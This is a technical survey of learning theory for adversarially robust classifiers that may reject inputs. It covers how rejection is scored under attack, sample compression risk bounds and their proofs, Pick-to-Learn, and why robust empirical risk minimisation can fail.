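# Sample compression and risk bounds for adversarially robust classifiers that may reject

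## What counts as an error when a classifier may reject?

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as the right digit to an image of a handwritten number. Small deliberate changes to the input can make a trained classifier give a wrong label, and the changed inputs are called adversarial examples. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) mentions stickers on a stop sign that led a state-of-the-art model to classify it as a speed limit sign. A classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that such changes do not make it give a wrong label.

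A selective classifier outputs either a label or the rejection symbol ⊥, which means that it declines to answer and leaves the input to a person or another test. The idea is older than the study of adversarial examples. In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri credit Chow with the first study of the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes rejecting an input because its label is ambiguous from rejecting it because there were few training data near it. An adversary adds another reason to reject, since it may have altered the input.

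Learning theory studies how many training examples a learner needs so that, with high probability, its classifier rarely errs on new inputs. One way to prove such a guarantee is compression, which applies when a fixed rule can rebuild the classifier from a few of the training examples. Any such guarantee requires a definition of error, and there are several possible definitions when a classifier may reject inputs.

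### Sample, risk and guarantee

Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input and y its correct label, drawn from a fixed probability distribution D. With two classes, y is −1 or +1. The learner receives a training sample of m independent draws from D. A loss assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a classifier's behaviour on a single pair, usually 0 for no error and 1 for an error. The risk of a classifier is its expected loss on a fresh pair from D, which is the probability of an error if the loss is always 0 or 1. Because D is unknown, the learner cannot compute the risk and can only count errors on the sample.

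The number of errors on a sample can be misleading. If a classifier errs on 1% of all pairs, the chance that 100 independent draws contain none of those pairs is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. With 500 draws it is still about 0.7%. Because an unlucky sample can't be ruled out, guarantees take the form "with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the risk is at most ε". Here ε limits how often the classifier errs on new data, and δ limits how often the procedure, run on new samples, produces a classifier whose risk exceeds ε.

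The learner also picks its classifier after seeing the sample, so a guarantee has to allow for the richness of the class H of candidates. The standard measure of richness is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that a class of two-valued functions can label in every possible way. Thresholds on the real line, which output 1 from some cut point upwards and 0 below it, have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but they cannot label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Functions that output 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it have VC dimension 2. They can label two points in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and omits the middle one. A small VC dimension keeps the number of achievable labellings small. For example, ten points have 1,024 possible labellings, of which thresholds produce 11 and intervals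 56.

Theorems in this area cover two settings. In the realisable setting, some classifier in H has zero risk, and the learner must achieve risk at most ε. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, and the learner must come within ε of the lowest risk in H. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, define both settings for selective classifiers. In each, the learner must meet its target with probability at least 1 − δ, using the same sample size for every distribution the setting allows. Their definitions allow the learner to be improper, meaning that it may output any function, even one outside H, such as a majority vote over several members of H.

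### The robust loss with rejection

A perturbation map U describes the adversary. For each input x, it gives the set U(x) of inputs that the adversary may substitute for x, typically all points within some distance r of x. The correct label stays y whatever the adversary does. The set U(x) includes x, so the adversary may also leave the input unchanged. In this setting, the adversary acts only on new inputs, after training.

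The ordinary robust loss is the worst case over this set:

loss(h; x, y) = 1 if h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x), and 0 otherwise.

*Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) derives realisable and agnostic robust learning from the standard definitions by this one substitution. For a selective classifier the ordinary robust loss leaves no reason ever to reject, because ⊥ differs from y and therefore costs as much as a wrong label. Palumbo and colleagues use a different loss, the robust loss with rejection:

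loss(h; x, y) = 1 if h(x) ≠ y, or if h(z) is neither y nor ⊥ for some z in U(x), and 0 otherwise.

On the clean input the classifier has to give the right label. On a perturbed input it may give the right label or decline.

Two different failures make up this loss. One is a clean rejection, h(x) = ⊥. The other is an accepted wrong answer, meaning that somewhere in U(x) the classifier outputs a label other than y. A wrong label on the clean input needs no separate entry, since x belongs to U(x). The risk is the probability that at least one of the two failures occurs, so

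max(Pr[clean rejection], Pr[accepted wrong answer]) ≤ risk ≤ Pr[clean rejection] + Pr[accepted wrong answer].

A single bound on the risk therefore covers both rates. If the risk is at most 2%, for at least 98% of fresh pairs the classifier labels the clean input correctly and no allowed perturbation makes it output a wrong label. Palumbo and colleagues likewise note that the error bound in one of their theorems also limits the rate of rejections on clean data.

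Al Makdah and colleagues measure the two failures separately. Their nominal error is the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier mislabels or rejects, and their adversarial error is the share of perturbed inputs that it accepts and mislabels. They model the attack as a change in the distribution of inputs, not as a worst case over a set U(x). A classifier that rejects everything has zero adversarial error and the largest possible nominal error. They prove that enlarging the rejection zone strictly raises the nominal error and strictly lowers the adversarial error, however one chooses the zone. But their proof integrates the densities over the added region, so the nominal error rises only if clean inputs fall there. Extending the zone into regions without clean inputs does not raise the nominal error, and much of the benefit of rejection comes from such regions.

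A selective classifier can be written as a pair h = (h_c, h_r), where h_c labels every input and h_r determines whether to output that label or ⊥. Both functions are two-valued, so their classes have VC dimensions, d_c and d_r respectively. The older practice was to reject wherever the labelling function's score is close to zero. Cortes and colleagues let the two functions vary separately because, in a one-dimensional example they give, no rule of that kind produces the best rejection region.

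### A worked case on the line

Let inputs be real numbers. All negatives lie at or below a point n, all positives lie at or above a larger point p, and both n and p occur with positive probability. The adversary can move an input by at most r.

We first take a single threshold t, which labels points + from t upwards and − below. The adversary can push the negative at n as far as n + r, so t must be above n + r. It can pull the positive at p down to p − r, so t can be at most p − r. Such a t exists exactly when p − n > 2r.

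With two cut points, the classifier answers − up to the lower one, + from the upper one, and ⊥ in between. To avoid error, it must answer − at the clean negative n but nowhere that a positive can reach. Positives can reach everything from p − r upwards, so n < p − r. The same reasoning for positives gives the same condition, p − n > r. This condition is also sufficient: the classifier that answers − up to n, + from p, and ⊥ strictly between them makes no error. When p − n ≤ r, an error is unavoidable because the adversary can move the negative at n to p. If the classifier answers + there, it is wrong about the moved negative; otherwise, it is wrong about the clean positive. The risk is then at least the smaller of the probabilities of n and p.

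Rejection thus halves the gap required in the data, an instance of a more general halving of the radius. It also changes which problems are realisable. When the gap is between r and 2r, no threshold has zero risk under the ordinary robust loss, but a pair of cut points has zero risk under the robust loss with rejection. The class of such pairs is only slightly richer than the class of thresholds. Each pair labels points with a threshold and rejects those in an interval, so d_c = 1 and d_r = 2.

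Palumbo and colleagues use a case of this kind in a proof about learners without rejection. A negative example at −1 and a positive example at +1 each have probability one half, and the radius r is 1.5. The distance between them is 2, which lies between r and 2r. An adversary can move either input to 0, and a classifier that must give a label there is wrong about one of them, so its ordinary robust risk is at least one half. A classifier that labels −1 and +1 correctly and rejects the points between them has no robust error with rejection.

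### The objection to free rejection

The classifier in that last example answers correctly at −1 and declines at −0.999, and the robust loss with rejection counts no error. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) regard this as a defect of the loss. They argue that if a self-driving car's classifier rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, it may be unclear how the car should react, and a human may have to step in. An adversary who cannot force a wrong answer can still force a refusal, and this loss does not count that refusal as an error even when the perturbation is infinitesimal.

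They show that trained classifiers behave this way. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), a method from Stutz and colleagues, combines adversarial training with the rejection of low-confidence inputs. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, CCAT rejected 1.82% of clean test images and, with perturbations of up to 0.4 per pixel, reached 75.50% accuracy by the measure corresponding to the robust loss with rejection. But for 99.30% of the test images, it rejected at least one perturbation no larger than 0.02.

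Their remedy makes the cost of a rejection depend on the distance d that the adversary has moved the input. The cost lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with d, on the ground that a classifier should handle small changes, while for large ones declining may be the best it can do. They define a total robust loss, which is 1 if the adversary can reach an accepted wrong label and otherwise the highest rejection cost that it can reach. They study two cost functions:

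- The step loss puts the cost at 1 for d ≤ α₀r and at 0 beyond, for some α₀ between 0 and 1.
- The ramp loss puts it at (1 − d/r)^t, which for positive t falls gradually to zero at the edge of the adversary's range.

Since the right cost of rejection may be unknown at training time, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve. For each α between 0 and 1, the curve gives the probability that the classifier rejects some point within distance αr of the input or accepts a wrong label at some point within distance r. At α = 0 this is the risk under the robust loss with rejection, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary robust risk. If the cost of rejecting a point at distance d from the input is non-increasing and runs smoothly from 1 at d = 0 to 0 at d = r, the expected total robust loss is a weighted average of the curve. For the ramp loss with t = 1, the weights are equal.

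On the line, the stricter requirement means that the classifier must answer − as far as n + αr. It still must not answer − from p − r upwards, so zero error requires p − n > (1 + α)r. The required gap grows linearly with α, from r when no rejection of a perturbed input counts as an error to 2r when every such rejection does. The same condition follows from a bound that Chen and colleagues prove for binary classification under any norm-based distance.

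The objection matters more for some classifiers than for others. In the MNIST experiment with perturbations of up to 0.4, CCAT's loss is 0.245 when rejecting perturbed inputs carries no penalty. It rises to 0.994 under a step loss that penalises rejecting inputs perturbed by up to 5% of that maximum. The method that Chen and colleagues propose rejects an input when the predictions in a small neighbourhood of it disagree. The loss of the version built on standard adversarial training rises from 0.096 to 0.097 under the same change. A classifier with a low robust loss with rejection may therefore behave sensibly near clean inputs, but the low loss is not evidence that it does.

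The choice of cost function can also reverse the ranking of two methods. With perturbations of up to 0.3, the new method beats TRADES (another form of adversarial training) with confidence-based rejection under every step loss tested. Under the ramp loss with t = 2, it does worse, 0.133 against 0.075, because it tends to reject inputs with large perturbations that TRADES still labels correctly.

### A fixed price per rejection

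The older approach, as formulated by Cortes and colleagues, assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong label, a fixed loss c to a rejection and 0 to a correct label. If c = 0, it is optimal to reject everything. If c ≥ 1/2, rejecting has no advantage, because a random guess between two labels has an average loss of 1/2. For values of c in between, the ideal classifier rejects an input exactly when the better of the two labels would be wrong with probability at least c.

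*ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) extends the loss with rejection to adversarial training by taking its worst case over all inputs within the adversary's range. Rejecting a perturbed input therefore also incurs a loss of c. The paper's generalisation bound covers only linear models.

In the robust loss with rejection, rejecting a clean input incurs a loss of 1, and rejecting a perturbed one incurs no loss. The classifier cannot distinguish the two, since the same point may be a clean positive or a shifted negative, so rejecting everything is a poor strategy even though most rejections incur no loss. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) lets the rejection loss vary with the input, but this would not reproduce the robust loss, because there the loss depends on which point is rejected, whereas here it depends on whether that point was perturbed.

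The table shows the differences for the example with inputs at −1 and +1 and radius 1.5. It gives the risk of four classifiers under four losses, for a penalty c between 0 and 1/2.

| Classifier | Ordinary robust loss | Robust loss with rejection | Step loss, α₀ = 0.2 | Price c, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rejects everything strictly between −1 and +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | c |
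| Rejects only from −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | c |
| Rejects every input | 1 | 1 | 1 | c |

Chen and colleagues' objection, in its simplest form, is that the robust loss with rejection does not distinguish the wide rejection zone from the narrow one. The step loss does distinguish them. Under the priced loss, however, a classifier that answers every clean input correctly scores no better in this example than one that never answers, because the adversary can force a rejection in both cases and the risk counts only the worst case.

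Another approach is to fix the share of inputs that the classifier must accept, called its coverage, instead of setting a penalty for rejection. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) takes this approach and minimises the selective risk under attack (roughly, the error rate among accepted inputs) at a required coverage.

In the theory of sample sizes, the choice of loss determines how much the realisable setting assumes. If every rejection carries a positive penalty, zero risk under attack means that, with probability one, the classifier neither rejects nor errs anywhere within the adversary's range. This is equivalent to zero risk under the ordinary robust loss. (Cortes and colleagues, working without an adversary, likewise call a problem realisable when some classifier never rejects and labels every point correctly.) On the line, zero risk in this sense requires a gap above 2r, whereas a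 gap above r is enough under the robust loss with rejection.

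## Why does a classifier rebuilt from a few examples have low risk?

A learner that looks for an axis-aligned rectangle in the plane can output the smallest one that contains all the positive examples in its sample. At most four examples determine this rectangle, one for each side, so it can be redrawn from those alone. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, use this case to introduce sample compression, an idea they trace to Littlestone and Warmuth (1986). The remaining examples can be used to test the rectangle almost as if they were new data, except that the learner looked at all of them before choosing which ones to keep.

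### The two maps

A compression scheme of size k consists of two maps. The compression map κ selects at most k examples from a sample S of m labelled examples. The reconstruction map ρ takes only the selected examples and outputs a classifier ρ(κ(S)). The scheme is consistent if this classifier has zero loss on all m examples, including those that κ discarded.

The designer must fix ρ before drawing the sample, but ρ may use anything known by then, such as the class H or the perturbation map U. The map κ may depend on the whole sample, and there is no limit on how long it takes to compute a good selection.

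Cai and colleagues' definition also lets κ pass on a short string of extra bits, and it requires the limits on examples and bits to hold for samples of every length. A risk bound at a particular m needs only a limit that holds at that m. Floyd and Warmuth (1995) found schemes of size d for maximum classes, which have as many labellings as VC dimension d permits. They conjectured that, under the ordinary loss without an adversary, a number of examples proportional to d is enough for every class of VC dimension d.

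### The bound and its proof

Let the loss be always 0 or 1, and let the rebuilt classifier have zero loss on the whole sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

risk ≤ (k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

The proof starts with k positions chosen without looking at the sample, say the first k. Applying ρ to the examples at those positions gives a classifier h. Because the draws are independent and ρ is a fixed function, the other m − k examples are independent of h and can serve as a test set. If h has risk above ε, it has zero loss on any given one of them with probability below 1 − ε, and on all of them with probability below (1 − ε)^(m−k).

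But κ picks its positions after seeing the sample, and it may have picked them precisely because the resulting classifier passes. The remedy is to count the possible picks. There are m^k ordered lists of k positions, if a position may occur more than once. If the final classifier has zero loss on the sample and risk above ε, then at least one of these lists produces a classifier that passes its test despite a risk above ε. The probability that any list does so is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate lists, which is at most

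m^k (1 − ε)^(m−k) ≤ m^k e^(−ε(m−k)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

With m = 10,000, k = 20 and δ = 0.05, k ln m is 184.2 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the bound is 187.2/9,980, or about 1.9%. Almost all of this comes from choosing the 20 examples after seeing the data. If the classifier had been fixed beforehand, 9,980 new examples without an error would limit its risk to 3.0/9,980, or 0.03%. Increasing the confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the bound only to 2.0%.

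The number of possible picks depends on what ρ is allowed to use:

- If ρ ignores the order of the kept examples, the number of k-element subsets replaces m^k. This lowers the numerator by about ln(k!), which is 42.3 for k = 20, and the bound falls to about 1.5%.
- Repetition is free in the ordered version, since m^k already counts lists in which an example appears several times. This matters when ρ divides the list into subsamples that may overlap.
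- A string of b extra bits multiplies the count by 2^b and adds b ln 2 to the numerator. At m = 10,000, one more kept example costs as much as about 13 bits, and the order of 20 examples is worth about 61.

Neither the class H nor its VC dimension appears in the bound, and the rebuilt classifier need not belong to H. The richness of H matters indirectly, because a scheme with small k may be hard to find for a rich class. The bound soon becomes useless as k grows. At m = 10,000, it exceeds 100% for an ordered scheme that keeps a tenth of the sample.

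### Why rejection makes no difference to the proof

The only fact about the loss that the proof uses is that a fixed classifier with risk above ε has zero loss on a fresh pair with probability below 1 − ε. This holds for any loss that takes only the values 0 and 1 and depends only on the classifier and the pair. The robust loss with rejection meets these conditions because it depends on the classifier's outputs at the clean input and every point of U(x), but has a single value, 0 or 1, for the pair (x, y). U(x) can therefore be infinite, and the perturbed versions of one input can closely resemble each other, since only the training pairs must be independent.

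*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) states this bound for the ordinary robust loss. The same proof works for the robust loss with rejection, with no new step. The third symbol that the rebuilt function can output doesn't affect the proof, which never uses the set of possible outputs.

The kept examples must be original training pairs, even when the learner trains on perturbed copies of them. If perturbed copies could be kept, m^k would no longer count the possible picks, because the copies are not among the m examples and U(x) may contain infinitely many of them. Montasser and colleagues therefore replace each perturbed point with the training example it came from before they apply the bound.

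### A scheme that keeps one example

In the worked case on the line, all negatives lie at or below n, all positives lie at or above p, and p − n is greater than the adversary's reach r. A single example is then enough to rebuild the classifier. The compression map keeps only q, the smallest positive example in the sample. The rebuilt classifier outputs − below q − r, rejects from q − r up to q, and outputs + from q upwards. If the sample contains no positive example, the compression map keeps nothing and the rebuilt classifier outputs − everywhere.

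Every positive training example x lies at or above q, so the classifier answers + on the clean input. The adversary can move x down only as far as x − r, which is at least q − r, and there the classifier either answers + or rejects.

A negative training example x satisfies x ≤ n < p − r ≤ q − r, so the classifier labels the clean input −. The adversary can raise it to at most x + r, which is below q, so the classifier still either outputs − or rejects. The rebuilt classifier therefore has zero robust loss with rejection on the whole sample. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is (6.9 + 3.0)/999, or about 1.0%.

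In this case, we can also bound the risk directly. The classifier errs only on positives below q. Its risk exceeds ε only if all m draws miss the lowest positives with total probability ε, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^m. With the same m and δ, this gives a bound of 0.3%. The compression bound is about three times as large because it allows for any of the 1,000 examples being the one kept, whereas the direct argument relies on κ always keeping the lowest positive.

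The same method works for rectangles if the adversary can shift each coordinate by at most r, some rectangle contains all the positives, and every negative lies more than r beyond one of its sides. We keep the positives, at most four, that determine the smallest rectangle around all the positive examples. The rebuilt classifier answers + inside this rectangle, rejects in a band of width r around it, and answers − everywhere else. The adversary cannot move a positive example beyond the band, or a negative example, which starts outside the band, into the rectangle. For m = 1,000, keeping four unordered examples gives a risk bound of about 2.8%.

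### Stable compression and the missing logarithm

Both of these schemes are stable, meaning that κ still selects the same examples if we delete a training example it did not keep. The proof has not used this property. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* that stability removes the factor ln m from the bound, and Montasser and colleagues write out the argument for the robust loss.

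Before looking at the sample, cut it into 2k blocks of equal size. The kept examples lie in at most k of these blocks. Choose k blocks that contain all of them and delete the others. The deletion removes only examples that κ did not keep, so κ makes the same selection from the remaining half and ρ rebuilds the same classifier. The classifier therefore depends on k blocks alone, and the m/2 examples in the deleted blocks are a fresh test set. There are fewer than 4^k ways to choose k blocks out of 2k, so 4^k takes the place of m^k:

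risk ≤ 2(k ln 4 + ln(1/δ)) / (m − 2k).

The bound has a factor of 2 because only half of the sample is used for testing, and the 2k in the denominator accounts for samples that do not divide evenly into blocks. For m = 10,000 and k = 20, the bound is 0.62%, compared with 1.9% for an ordered list without stability.

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth had already shown in 1994 that stable schemes have low risk on average. Suppose we draw m + 1 examples and set one aside at random. If κ would not have kept that example when given all m + 1, removing it does not change the rebuilt classifier, which therefore has zero loss on it. κ would have kept it with probability at most k/(m + 1), so the expected risk is also at most this value, or 0.2% here. Bousquet and colleagues note that the difficulty was to prove a comparable bound that holds with high probability for a single sample. Their main application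 is the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. They proved that in n dimensions it needs on the order of n/ε + (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples when a separating hyperplane exists, which settled a question Vapnik and Chervonenkis raised in 1974.

Campi and Garatti (2023) sharpened the bound for stable schemes. They bound the probability that κ changes its selection when it receives the kept examples and one fresh example. This also bounds the risk of a consistent scheme, because if the selection doesn't change, the rebuilt classifier has zero loss on every example κ received, including the fresh one. In the one-point scheme on the line, the risk equals the probability of a change, since κ changes its selection exactly when a positive below q arrives. The bound also applies to however many examples κ keeps, so k doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

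Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, give a short proof of Campi and Garatti's bound and show that no better one follows from stability (also called "preference") alone. Their worst case uses numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The compression map keeps numbers in increasing order as long as the kth smallest is below the kth threshold. Each threshold is slightly above the bound for the number of examples kept so far. If the map stops before keeping the whole sample, a fresh number changes the selection with probability slightly higher than the bound allows. As the gap between the thresholds and the bound shrinks, the probability of stopping early approaches δ, the failure rate the bound permits.

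The table gives the four bounds at δ = 0.05. The last column is for a scheme that keeps 5% of the sample.

| Scheme | m = 1,000, k = 1 | m = 10,000, k = 20 | m = 10,000, k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, ordered list | 1.0% | 1.9% | 49% |
| Any, unordered set | 1.0% | 1.5% | 21% |
| Stable, block argument of Bousquet and colleagues | 0.88% | 0.62% | 15% |
| Stable, bound that Paccagnan and Tirlea prove tight | 0.68% | 0.36% | 5.7% |

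Stability hardly matters when k is 1. When k is 500, the bound has little practical use without stability, but with stability it is only slightly above the share of examples kept.

### A robust learner that corrects its mistakes

Montasser and colleagues use stable compression to analyse a simple robust learner without rejection. This learner relies on an online learner, which receives labelled points one at a time and updates its classifier after each mistake. For some classes, an online learner can keep its total number of mistakes within a fixed limit, however long the sequence, provided that some member of the class labels every point correctly. The smallest achievable limit is called the Littlestone dimension of the class.

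The procedure, CycleRobust, goes through the training sample in order. For each example (x, y), it queries an attack oracle to check whether the current classifier outputs y on all of U(x). If not, the oracle returns a point z in U(x) where the output is not y, and the online learner receives z with the label y as a correction. CycleRobust repeats these passes until one produces no corrections. In the realisable setting, some member of H labels all the corrections correctly, so the mistake limit applies and the procedure must end with zero robust loss on the sample.

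The kept examples are the original pairs (x, y) that led to corrections, and there are at most L of them, where L is the Littlestone dimension. Running the procedure on these pairs alone produces the same corrections in the same order, because the online learner ignores points it already labels correctly. The scheme is stable for the same reason. The oracle must also return the same z whenever it receives the same query, or the second run could differ from the first. The bound for stable schemes then gives risk at most ε from on the order of (L + ln(1/δ))/ε examples.

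But L can be much larger than the VC dimension. For a class of n thresholds on the line, L is log₂ n, which grows without bound with n, although the VC dimension is 1. The one-point scheme on the line avoids this problem because it uses the order of the points directly.

The block argument applies unchanged to classifiers that may reject, but CycleRobust does not. An ordinary online learner receives the one right answer at z as its correction. When the classifier may reject, both y and ⊥ are acceptable at a perturbed input, while only y is acceptable at the clean one. Extending CycleRobust to rejection would therefore require an online learner with a mistake bound that holds even when two answers are acceptable.

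### What the bound certifies

A compression bound limits the average loss over fresh pairs from the same distribution D, under the same perturbation map U. It does not guarantee a correct answer on any particular input. An adversary could fool a classifier with a risk of 1.9% every time on one kind of input, as long as that kind makes up no more than 1.9% of the data. The bound no longer applies if the adversary can move inputs further than U allows or if the inputs come from a distribution other than D. The sample size m must count only independent draws, so rotated or cropped copies of the same image do not increase it.

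The risk of a classifier that can reject is a rate per input, so a bound on it does not limit the share of the classifier's answers that are wrong. Users who see only the accepted answers could mistake it for such a limit. Suppose an adversary attacks every input, forcing a wrong answer on 1.9% of them and a rejection on the rest. Every answer the classifier gives under attack is then wrong, yet its risk may be only 1.9%.

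The bound holds with probability 1 − δ for one scheme chosen beforehand. Someone who tries ten schemes on the same data and reports the best has to divide δ by ten, which adds only ln 10, about 2.3, to the numerator.

The most demanding condition is zero loss on the sample. Under the robust loss with rejection, checking a clean training input x takes a single evaluation, but the classifier must also give no wrong label anywhere in U(x), which is usually an infinite set. On the line, checking the ends of an interval is enough, but there is no such shortcut for neural networks in general.

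A failed attack does not prove the claim. Montasser and colleagues distinguish a perfect attack oracle, which finds a wrong answer whenever one exists, from an imperfect one, which may miss it. They note that a perfect oracle is generally intractable even for simple sets U(x), and that the attacks used in practice are imperfect. One such attack is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the loss.

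An imperfect attack can still support a weaker bound. Let the loss be 1 if a particular attack procedure succeeds against the classifier and 0 otherwise. If the procedure is deterministic and fixed, the proof applies to this loss, and compression limits how often that procedure will succeed on new data. Montasser and colleagues reach this type of guarantee differently, by having the learner output a classifier that has withstood enough attacks in a row. They stress that a stronger attack may succeed far more often against the same classifier.

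The proof needs zero loss only on the examples outside the kept list. If an example is hard to verify, κ can add it to the list and ρ can ignore it. At m = 10,000, each such example raises the risk bound by about 0.09 percentage points. Bounds that allow some training errors have a similar effect.

### Bounds for trained neural networks

Standard training of a neural network uses every example, so the trained network can't be rebuilt from a small set of them. Until recently, no compression scheme existed for deep networks, according to *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025). Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti provided one in 2023 with Pick-to-Learn, a procedure that wraps around any training algorithm and makes its output depend on only a subset of the data.

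*Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes how Pick-to-Learn builds a compression set. It starts from an initial model and evaluates it on the whole training set. It moves the example with the largest loss into the compression set, trains the model on that set, and evaluates it again on the remaining examples. It repeats these steps until the model makes no error on the examples outside the set. In practice, it stops when the cross-entropy loss on each of those examples is below ln 2, about 0.69, which means the model gives the correct label a probability above one half.

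This procedure is a compression scheme because rerunning it on the kept examples alone produces the same model, provided that the random seeds and the rule for ties stay the same. At each step, the procedure keeps the example with the largest loss in the full training set. That example also has the largest loss among the kept examples, so the rerun makes the same picks. Adding back some of the discarded examples does not change the result either, so the scheme is stable and the sharpest bound in the table applies. The number of kept examples, and therefore the bound, depends on how many examples the model needs before it gets all the others right.

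Later, *Sample Compression Unleashed* extended the bounds to real-valued losses, and the 2025 paper applied Pick-to-Learn to continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) adapted it to control problems, where each example is a system state with a numerical value. This version may stop once the error on every remaining example is below a chosen threshold.

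A drawback of Pick-to-Learn is that it replaces the usual training procedure. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, avoid this by training a second model, the surrogate, which has a compression bound. When two models give an input the same label, they are both right or both wrong. The risk of the original model is therefore at most the risk of the surrogate plus the probability that the two disagree. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate that probability. They apply the method, using surrogates with bounds from compression and from two other theories, to four networks: a convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet18 on the CIFAR10 image set, and the language models DistilBERT and GPT2 on Amazon product reviews. They report bounds well below 100%, much tighter than earlier computable bounds that hold for an unmodified network.

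The losses in this work are the ordinary error rate, cross-entropy and, in the control setting, a prediction error. Nobody seems to have computed a compression bound for a trained network under a robust loss, with or without rejection, but the theory does not rule it out. Paccagnan and Tirlea point out that Pick-to-Learn can certify a generic property of a model, and "correct on the clean input and never wrong on a perturbed one" is such a property.

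Verification is again the obstacle. In a robust version of Pick-to-Learn, an imperfect attack could help to choose the next example to add, for example by ranking those that have not yet passed verification. But the procedure can stop only when there is proof that no example outside the compression set has a wrong answer anywhere in its perturbation set. The surrogate method would require similar verification, because the two models would have to agree on all of U(x), not just on x, for each unlabelled input x.

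## Why is it not enough to minimise robust error on the training sample?

The most direct robust learner is a robust empirical risk minimiser (RERM), which picks a member of the class H with the fewest robust errors on the training sample. For selective classifiers, it counts errors by the robust loss with rejection. Adversarial training, which fits a neural network to perturbed training inputs, approximates an RERM. Without an adversary, minimising training error works for every class of finite VC dimension, and the proof doesn't involve compression. An RERM, however, can fail at every sample size.

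### The ordinary argument

If a classifier is fixed in advance, its error rate on a large sample is close to its risk. A learner that picks from H after seeing the sample needs this to hold for all members of H at once, which is called uniform convergence. H is usually infinite, so we add up the probabilities of failure over the patterns of errors that its members make on a finite set of examples, rather than over the members themselves.

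Suppose that some member of H has risk above ε but makes no error on the m training examples. On a second sample of m examples, it would probably make at least εm/2 errors. If we pool the 2m examples and split them at random into two halves, the chance that any one pattern of at least εm/2 errors falls entirely in the second half is at most 2^(−εm/2). If H has VC dimension d, its members produce at most (2em/d)^d patterns of errors on the pooled examples. The number of patterns grows polynomially in m while the chance for each shrinks exponentially, so the sum of these chances over all patterns soon becomes negligible.

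*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the resulting theorem and credits it to Vapnik (1982) and to Blumer and colleagues (1989). On the order of (1/ε)(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough for a learner that returns any member of H with no training errors.

### Counting robust errors

The same argument applies to the robust loss if we count patterns of robust errors. Whether a classifier has a robust error on (x, y) depends on its labels throughout U(x), so two classifiers that agree on every training input can still have different patterns. The relevant measure of richness is therefore the VC dimension of the robust loss class, which contains, for each h in H, the function that maps (x, y) to h's robust loss there. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, note that if this dimension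 is finite, RERM succeeds with a sample size proportional to it.

The VC dimension of the robust loss class is often the same as that of H. On the line, a threshold t has a robust error on a positive example x exactly when t > x − r, which is again a threshold rule with the input shifted by r. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (2018) shows that the dimension is also unchanged for half-spaces when the adversary can move an input by a limited distance in some norm. In other cases the dimension can be larger or smaller than that of H. For an extreme example of a smaller one, suppose H contains all functions and the adversary can replace any input with any other. Then only the two constant functions can avoid robust errors, so the robust loss class has VC dimension 1, while H has infinite VC dimension.

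If each U(x) has at most u elements, this limits how much larger the dimension can be. Take a class of VC dimension 1, which can label N points in at most N + 1 ways. The perturbation sets of n examples contain at most nu points, so there are at most nu + 1 patterns of robust errors. All 2^n patterns can occur only if 2^n ≤ nu + 1, so n is at most 13 when u is 1,000 and at most 24 when u is a million. For a class of VC dimension d, the limit grows roughly as d log u. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) cites a result of Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour that a single run of RERM needs about d log(u)/ε examples. The limit on the dimension disappears when U(x) is infinite.

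### A class of VC dimension 1 with arbitrarily many error patterns

Montasser and colleagues construct a class where it matters that the limit disappears. Choose n inputs x₁, …, xₙ whose perturbation sets U(x₁), …, U(xₙ) do not overlap. The class has one classifier h_b for each string b of n zeros and ones. Each h_b labels every point + except for one point in U(xᵢ) for each position i where b has a 1, which it labels −. This point is never xᵢ itself, and no other classifier in the class labels it −.

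For n = 2, let a and b′ be two perturbations of x₁, and let c and d′ be two perturbations of x₂:

| Classifier | Points labelled − | Robust error on (x₁, +) | Robust error on (x₂, +) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | none | no | no |
| h₁₀ | a | yes | no |
| h₀₁ | c | no | yes |
| h₁₁ | b′ and d′ | yes | yes |

All four patterns of robust errors occur, so the robust loss class has VC dimension at least 2. But the class itself can't label any two points in all four ways. If one classifier labels both points −, as h₁₁ does with b′ and d′, every other classifier labels both +. If one classifier labels the first point − and a different one labels the second −, no classifier labels both −. The same reasoning holds for any n, so the class has VC dimension 1 and its robust loss class has VC dimension at least n.

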